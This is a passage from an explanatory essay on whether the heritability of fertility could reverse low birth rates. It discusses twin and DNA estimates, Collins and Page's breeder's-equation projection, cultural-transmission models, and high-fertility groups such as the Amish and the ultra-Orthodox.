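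The most recent estimates are mostly lower. Young, Erten and colleagues (2026), in *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits*, estimated 12.8 per cent for 4,602 Dutch women, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Data on 785,604 people gave a much more precise estimate of 2.2 per cent. A third estimate, adjusted for the parents' DNA to remove the effects of family background, was 2.7 per cent.

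These figures are lower than the twin estimates partly because the DNA methods mostly measure common alleles and miss rare ones. Twin studies may also overestimate the genetic effect, for example if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do. Finally, different alleles may affect family size in different countries and decades. Their effects would then partly cancel when researchers combine the data, and 2 or 3 per cent would be too low for any one country at any one time. But an allele that raises fertility in one decade and not in the next cannot drive a long recovery.

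### What parents pass on

Parents can pass on a tendency to have large families through culture as well as genes. In twin studies of low-fertility populations, genes generally account for more of the variation in fertility than shared upbringing does, but these proportions can change quickly. For predicting population size, it doesn't matter which kind of inheritance is involved, as long as it lasts. The main difference is that children can't give up their parents' alleles, but they can give up their parents' religion and learn from friends, teachers and strangers.

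Inherited differences in fertility seem to come partly from differences in what people want. Danish researchers asked twins when they had first tried to have a child. The heritability of that age was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, and about a tenth of the genetic variation in number of children overlapped with the genetic variation in that age. American data suggest that genes affect family size partly through the number of children people want. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* treats inherited differences in the ability to conceive as a minor factor, because no one has found them in periods without contraception.

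Large families seem to lead to more descendants in later generations. Among Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929, the genetic influences on number of children and number of grandchildren were the same, which agrees with the Uppsala records. A Danish study found that the 8.8 per cent of people born in 1968–69 who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1 per cent of the births to their cohort by the end of 1994. The cohort was only 25 or 26 years old by then, so some of the difference may come from having children earlier rather than having more.

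### A forecast from the breeder's equation

The best-known forecast based on these findings is by Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. They started from the UN's method, which assumes that a country's fertility, once it has completed the demographic transition, fluctuates around a fixed long-term average. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, which farmers use to predict the results of selection:

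R = h²S

Here h² is heritability, S (the selection differential) is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and R is how far their offspring should exceed it. If a farmer breeds only from cattle whose milk yield is 10 litres a day above average, and the heritability of milk yield is 0.3, their daughters should give about 3 litres a day more than average.

Large families contribute more people to the next generation, even though no one selects human parents for their fertility. Collins and Page therefore used the difference between f, the average number of children per woman, and θ, the size of the family that the average child belongs to. To calculate θ, they assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur. With an average of two children, 135 women in every 1,000 would have none and 53 would have five or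 more. Those 53 women would have about 286 of the 2,000 children in the next generation.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, and this leads to a simple result:

θ = (average of squared family size) / (average family size) = (f² + f) / f = f + 1

The average child's family is therefore exactly one child larger than the average woman's, so the selection differential is 1 whatever the level of fertility. For example, if women average two children, the average child comes from a family of three children.

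Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3, the middle of the range they found in earlier research. Their projection uses five-year steps, with six steps to a generation, so each step adds 0.3 / 6 × 1 = 0.05 children per woman. A country with a fertility rate of 1.6 would return to 2.1 in ten steps, or 50 years. The table shows how much the recovery time depends on heritability.

| Heritability | Basis | Rise per generation | Years from 1.6 to 2.1 |
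|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Fisher's aristocrats | 0.40 | about 40 |
| 0.30 | Collins and Page | 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.15 | *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* | 0.15 | 100 |
| 0.10 | Tropf and colleagues | 0.10 | 150 |
| 0.027 | Young and colleagues | 0.027 | about 560 |

The last two rows may understate how fast selection would raise fertility, because they leave out most of the effect of rare alleles. But on these estimates, selection could restore replacement fertility within two generations, or it could take longer than the population would take to fall from eight billion to ten million at a constant fertility rate of 1.4.

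The Poisson assumption matters less. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* calls it unfortunate that Collins and Page did not use actual family sizes, but cites research in which the Poisson pattern fits well. For any distribution, the selection differential is the variance divided by the mean. In a population where women average 1.85 children with a variance of 1.53, the differential is 0.83, and each step adds 0.04 instead of 0.05.

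A more serious weakness is that the model puts no upper limit on fertility. It adds 0.05 at every step, whether women have one child or four, and heritability never falls. But according to the theory behind the model, selection uses up the variation it acts on, so heritability should decline as fertility recovers.

### The forecast and the record so far

In the median projection, the world has 12.4 billion people in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion when Collins and Page used the UN's assumption. World fertility at the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82. Most of the difference comes from places that have already completed the transition. Europe's fertility rate reaches 2.46 instead of 1.83, and its population stays at around 800 million instead of falling to 660 million. Africa's projection hardly changes, because the new equation applies to a stage that most African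 countries would reach too late to make a difference. Collins and Page gave the world population less than a 5 per cent chance of levelling off this century.

The equation behind this forecast implies that fertility in the Netherlands should have risen by about 0.12 between 2010 and 2022, but it fell by 0.31. In Singapore it should have risen by about 0.1 in a decade, but it fell by 0.37. The model allows for random fluctuations, and postponed births temporarily lower annual rates, so a decade of early data from two countries cannot refute the forecast.

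The gap between the projection and recent estimates is harder to dismiss for the world as a whole. In the projection, the global fertility rate begins at 2.52 in 2010–15 and, according to the economist Robin Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?*, starts to rise again in about 2060. The UN's estimate is already down to 2.25, close to the level projected for the end of the century. The UN now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, so revisions have lowered the ordinary forecast by about as much as including heritability raised it.

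Average fertility in developed countries fell from 2.81 children per woman in the early 1950s to 1.56 in the late 1990s, then recovered to 1.66 by 2005–10. Collins and Richards proposed that this recovery was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility, but it has not continued in many of those countries. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) also find no rebound where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has become low.

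Collins and Richards also modelled the recovery with a single gene, and its timing varied widely with their assumptions. They supposed that a change in the environment halves fertility from 3.6 to 1.8, except among women with a particular genotype. If 40 per cent of women have that genotype, fertility is above replacement again in the next generation. If only 1 per cent do, recovery takes seven generations when one copy of the protective allele is enough, and 19 when a woman needs two. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality, because fertility depends on a great many genes.

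### Inherited preferences and copied lifestyles

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, criticise demographers for assuming, from the experience of the past two centuries, that fertility decline is irreversible. They find this assumption highly suspect from an evolutionary point of view, because fertility is partly genetic and also responds to social and ecological conditions. This is a good reason not to treat low fertility as a law of nature, but it gives no basis for predicting when or how far births will recover.

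The model of cultural change in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) gives two possible answers. In the model, people get their preferences from their parents and copy their lifestyles from those around them. In the simpler version, everyone at first has a lifestyle that leads to many children. Some people would prefer one with fewer, but have no one to copy it from. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among them and average fertility drops. The people who still prefer larger families then have more children than the others, and their children share their preference. After some generations, fertility returns to its old level.

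In their second version, new lifestyles keep appearing. People can adopt one that nobody around them follows, and some children's preferences differ from their parents'. Royal Society's *A fertile future?* reports that fertility again fell and then partly recovered. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility may persist if new lifestyles continue to appear rapidly. In the terms of *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, invention then outpaces natural selection. A family that has resisted the appeal of careers and cities may be no better at resisting the next new lifestyle.

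The models are very simple, with no overlapping generations, governments, mass media or shortages of resources. They are useful mainly for showing that a forecast depends on how quickly new ways of life appear compared with how quickly large families multiply. Collins and Page accept that their own forecast assumes no further shocks of this kind, and they mention virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people interact as one possibility. They also argue that the growing part of the population may already have adapted to modern life, since its members have large families despite reliable contraception, low child mortality and paid work for women. If so, only a different kind of influence could reduce their fertility.

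### Groups with large families

A small religious community with a very high birth rate will eventually become the majority if it keeps growing while everyone else declines. This seems a more certain route to recovery, but Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that it can fail if the community's fertility falls below replacement or too many of its children leave.

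In the simplest version of their model, nobody joins the group from outside. If women in the group have f children on average and a share p of those children stay, the group grows only if:

p × f > 2.1

To avoid shrinking, a group that averages six children per woman must keep 35 per cent of those children as members. The share is just over half at four children per woman and 84 per cent at 2.5. A group with above-replacement fertility can therefore still shrink if too many children leave.

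People who join from outside make growth easier, but the margin between growth and decline can still be narrow. Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. In each generation, 80 per cent of daughters born in the group stay, and 25 per cent of those born outside join. Mothers' and daughters' fertility would be clearly correlated, yet the whole population would eventually shrink by about 1.3 per cent per generation. If 82 per cent stayed, it would grow. The example shows that inherited fertility doesn't guarantee growth, but it doesn't show that decline is more likely.

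Their evidence that high fertility is falling comes from surveys in 48 mostly developing countries, with nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had had by the age of 30. The number fell in all but two countries. In India they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and the number fell in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but in both groups women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

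Geruso and Spears (2023), who also worked on that paper, write that high fertility used to mean six children per woman, now means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8 (quoted in Kaufman).

That is true of large populations, but not yet of the groups people usually have in mind. Amish women in North America have about six children each, and around 85 per cent of those children remain Amish. That leaves about 5.1 Amish children per woman, nearly two and a half times the number needed for replacement, which is consistent with the group's doubling in size roughly every 22 years. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews have about 6.5 children per woman, so their numbers would grow even if only a third of the children stayed.

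If the roughly 400,000 Amish went on doubling every 22 years, they would outnumber the present population of the United States in about 215 years and reach eight billion in about 315. Even in the lower population projections, the rest of humanity would not have died out by then. But this extrapolation has the same fault as the one that gives 60 trillion people after 500 years. The Amish live by farming and running small businesses among neighbours who buy what they make, and they could not live the same way if they were the majority. Ultra-Orthodox fertility has fallen by about one child per woman since the early 2000s. If it went on falling at that rate, it would reach replacement in about 90 years.

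Both groups pass the test of Arenberg and colleagues by a wide margin today. The evidence from India and elsewhere gives reason to doubt that they will keep passing it for three centuries, but that evidence consists of averages over tens of millions of people, which can easily hide a small group that behaves differently. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups with high enough fertility and few enough members leaving may yet arise.

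Kaufman makes the related objection that their results cannot rule out genetic change. Every large group contains people with stronger and weaker desires for children. Alleles for a stronger desire could be spreading within all 16 Indian groups even as schooling and city life reduce the average desire in each. The paper acknowledges that its model's fixed probabilities of staying are incompatible with standard genetics. Its conclusion is therefore better supported for religious communities than for alleles.

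### Selection against cultural change

Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the decline. He finds it suspicious that people expect this effect to begin now, when it did not appear during the long decline of ancient Greece and Rome or in the last few centuries of falling births. The Roman comparison is weak because research on ancient demography suggests that the empire's population was roughly stable and that mainly the elite limited their families. The recent centuries are better evidence, since they include the whole demographic transition.

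A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Hanson that whether fertility will return to replacement is a fair question. The paper's point was that forecasts should include heritability as a force acting against decline. The co-author also challenged anyone who expects culture to keep fertility low indefinitely to explain how it can offset an effect that accumulates with every generation.

Over short periods, culture clearly affects fertility more than selection does. Mexico's fertility has fallen by about three children per generation since 1970, ten times as much as the breeder's equation would add with a heritability of 0.3. Tropf and colleagues found a strong genetic correlation of −0.62 between women's age at first birth and their number of children, so selection should have been favouring earlier births, but European women postponed them throughout the later twentieth century. Selection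 could have been slowly raising fertility all along without a visible effect on national birth rates.

Some simulations imply that inherited differences in fertility have a large effect on population size. Collins and Richards cite a model of England and Wales by Mike Murphy and Duolao Wang, in which even weak inheritance of fertility makes the population in 2050 two and a half times as large as it would be with none. Survey evidence from poorer countries suggests a smaller and more complicated effect. The economist Tom Vogl argues in *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* that resemblance between mothers and daughters first speeds up the fall in births and only later slows it. Before the transition, parents with more skills had more children, but they were also the first to start having fewer. Their many descendants then adopted small families early. Data from 40 countries fit this sequence,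 but Arenberg and colleagues describe the total effect on average fertility as small.

The case that selection will raise fertility is stronger over the long run than its recent effects suggest. Fertility cannot fall by another three children per generation in a country where it is already 1.2, so the largest cultural declines are over in much of the world. Selection, however, continues as long as heritable differences in fertility remain. Culture could keep fertility low for many centuries only if it kept changing in ways that also affected the descendants of people who resisted earlier changes. Kolk's second model shows that this is possible.

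Hanson adds that higher fertility would not solve what he regards as the deeper problem, that cultures drift towards habits that serve their members badly. If the Amish replaced everyone else, their culture might drift too, unless they were better at limiting change. His argument is speculative, but it exposes a weakness in many predictions of a religious takeover, which assume that a group can keep its customs while growing hundreds of times larger.

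### What a recovery would reveal about motives

Fertility could recover in several ways, with different implications for whether evolved motives track fitness. One possibility is that housing costs, long education or the difficulty of finding a partner have kept people from having as many children as they wanted. If those obstacles disappeared, births would rise within a few years, among people from small families as well as large ones. The baby boom after the Second World War was a change of this kind. American fertility rose from a little over two children per woman in the 1930s to about 3.6 at its peak. At 0.3 children per generation, selection would have needed more than a century to produce that rise.

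A fast recovery would be evidence that ordinary human motives can still produce growing populations in rich societies. It would be weaker evidence that these motives track fitness in general, because the baby boom ended while incomes were rising and nearly all children survived. If the motives reliably led people to have more descendants when conditions improved, fertility should have stayed high.

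A recovery in fertility through genetic selection would be slow, and it would come mostly from people whose parents and grandparents had large families. Alleles associated with wanting children, or with wanting them early, would become more common. Such a recovery would count against the idea that motives tracked fitness all along, because selection can raise average fertility only if the typical person leaves fewer descendants than someone with different inherited inclinations would in the same surroundings. The new generations would have more children because their desires had changed, for example from a general liking for sex and infants to a specific wish for a large family.

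If the Amish or a similar group brought about the recovery, their customs would spread, but human genes might hardly change. Amish people presumably feel hunger, sexual desire and affection for infants much as their neighbours do. They differ in their rules about schooling, technology, marriage and contraception, which leave fewer alternatives to raising a family. Their growth is evidence that the same evolved motives can lead to six children in one culture and 1.6 in another, so fitness depends on the combination of motives and customs.

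Any of these recoveries would count as a success by Cannell's low standard. A genetic recovery would be the correction that one of his commenters expected from selection. But such a correction would be needed only because existing motives had stopped keeping up with new conditions. It could take from 40 years to more than five centuries, according to estimates from twins and DNA.
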